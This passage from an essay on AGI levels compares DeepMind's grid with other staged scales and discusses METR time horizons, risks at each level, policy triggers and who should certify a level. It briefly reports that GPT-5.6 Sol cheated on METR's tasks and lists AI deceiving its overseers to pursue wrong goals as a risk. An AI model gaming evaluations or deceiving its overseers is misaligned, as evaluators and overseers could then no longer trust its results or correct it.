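METR's data support part of this objection. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty barely changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

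The objection matters less to people who care about the units themselves. A manager deciding whether to delegate a two-day project needs to know the horizon in hours, but does not need each extra hour to represent the same amount of intelligence. Measures without equal units can also show which of two systems is better. The grid's levels only need to rank systems in this way, since nothing in the grid implies that the step from Emerging to Competent is as large as the step from Competent to Expert.

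Converting one measure into another is riskier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons forecasters had derived from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a forecast based on benchmark scores can greatly overstate how much real research a system can do unaided, though each measure may still be right about its own tasks. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human times are for people new to a project.

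### Other staged scales

The grid is one of several scales that describe progress in stages.

| Scale | What changes between stages | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| SAE driving automation levels | Who drives, and under what conditions | 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere) |
| OpenAI's stages (2024) | The kind of work AI can do | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations |
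| OECD AI Capability Indicators (2025) | Ability in each of nine domains | 1 to 5 in each domain |

The driving levels from the engineering body SAE International inspired the grid but measure something different. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the car drives itself only under set conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 removes those conditions. The last step therefore adds generality, and no step measures how safely the car drives. Morris and colleagues think a Level 5 car would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI on their grid. Regulators have found the driving levels useful because they specify who is responsible for watching the road. In that respect the levels are closer to Morris and colleagues' separate autonomy scale than to the grid.

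In OpenAI's stages, AI systems first converse, then solve problems, act for a user, help invent things, and finally do the work of a whole organisation. The stages are easy to remember, but they don't specify how well a system must perform to reach each one, and systems need not reach them in order. For example, AI constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which looks like work from the invention stage, while the best agents still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects.

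The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI separately on language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. It placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain. Nine ratings can show uneven progress that a single level would hide, and they include physical abilities, which the grid leaves out. But each rating is coarse, so a domain could improve for years without changing level.

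### Risks at each level

Morris and colleagues intended their levels to help people discuss risk as well as progress. They link different concerns to different parts of the grid.

| Level | Main risks they expect |
|---|---|
| All narrow AI, Emerging AGI and Competent AGI | Mostly human actions, such as accidental or malicious misuse; for Emerging and Competent AGI, also tasks done wrongly |
| Expert AGI | Lost jobs and economic disruption, but fewer mistakes |
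| Exceptional AGI and superintelligence | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives the people in charge of it to pursue the wrong goal |

"Levels of AGI" also says that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change, and that international relations could become unstable if systems move between levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can respond. The first country with a superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

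The table is a reasonable guide to which problems will be largest at each level, but those problems can also appear at lower levels. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the wrong goal on a small scale when it cheated on METR's tasks, and nobody rates that model as Exceptional. Job losses also depend on which tasks a system can do. A system that matched the 90th percentile only at translation and bookkeeping would be an Expert Narrow AI but could still put many translators and bookkeepers out of work.

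So far, researchers have used the grid mainly as a shared vocabulary. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, in which Shah and colleagues focus on Exceptional AGI and consider it plausible that developers will build such a system by 2030. By choosing that level, they specified that their defences would have to withstand a system as good as the top 1% of skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Planners can use the level this way without certifying that any system has reached it, so the lack of a benchmark does little harm.

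### Can a level trigger policy?

A law that took effect when a system reached a certain level would need such a benchmark. It could also take effect too late, because a system may gain one dangerous skill well before it is generally competent. Suppose one task in a test of 100 measures skill at designing dangerous viruses. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on that task, but the median on only 40 tasks overall, would still be rated Emerging. If it lost the dangerous skill, its coverage would fall by one percentage point and its level would stay the same.

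Morris and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, for example if it gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They also point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards according to specific dangerous capabilities, and suggest adding tests of those capabilities to a benchmark for the grid.

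In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its own policy because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Morris and colleagues' table, revised four months later, still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved, so a rule that required safeguards only at that level would not have applied to the model.

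Dangerous skills therefore need their own triggers. A level is better suited to policies that respond to broad ability, such as support for workers across many occupations, because the need for them depends on how many tasks AI can do well. Even for these policies, governments would do better to act on coverage than on the level, because they can see coverage rising before it reaches the threshold.

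How early work on a safeguard has to start depends on the pace of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a safeguard takes a year to prepare, work has to start when the horizon is a tenth of the length that makes the safeguard necessary. For example, a government would have to start preparing for systems that can do ten-week projects once systems can do one-week projects.

Aguilera Briones distinguishes a standard for triggering protection from one for deciding whether AGI has arrived. It is reasonable to accept false alarms from a protective trigger in order to act early, but not from a public verdict that changes contracts or legal duties, because both sides must be able to rely on it. A single threshold is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

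### Who should declare a level reached?

Whoever sets the test for AGI also influences when companies can announce they have built it. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes judging a definition partly by the institutions behind it. The method, DAF-AGI, rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it leads to a clear test, requires breadth, states its position on autonomy, specifies the comparison group and keeps the same meaning over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

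The audit rates the DeepMind grid high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other three criteria. According to the audit, Google DeepMind wrote the grid and is still linked to the choice of benchmarks, certification and revision. It also builds the Gemini models that the grid would rate. Aguilera Briones stresses that such an interest makes the definition less suitable as a public standard, though it does not make a result false.

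The paper applies the method to the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance at a chosen set of tasks. Some of that evidence, such as low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, is now out of date. But people who claim that a system is AGI can still largely determine the verdict by choosing the tasks.

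Suppose a system's pass rates in 20 equally weighted categories are 22%, 26%, 30% and so on up to 98%. Its overall pass rate is 60%. If its developer looks at the results and then defines "cognitive tasks" as the best five categories, the pass rate becomes 90%. The system then qualifies under a 90% rule because the definition changed, even though every score is accurate. A critic could instead choose the worst five categories and report 30%.

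The obvious protection is to fix the tasks, weights, human baseline and pass mark before anyone tests the system, and to apply later changes only to later systems. One organisation should also write the test and another run it, and outsiders should be able to challenge the result. Aguilera Briones adds that moving the decision from a foreign laboratory to a government or a favoured domestic company would not be enough, since that changes who controls the threshold without making them more accountable. These conditions are sensible, although one person selected the paper's definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and nobody has independently checked the ratings.

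Independent testers such as METR and Epoch AI are the closest existing candidates for running the test, but their capacity is limited. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some releases. Its list, last updated in May 2026, had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A regulator that attached legal duties to Competent AGI would have to test every plausible candidate, whereas a nonprofit can choose which models to measure. The regulator would also have to test models on far more kinds of task and would need access to them before their release.
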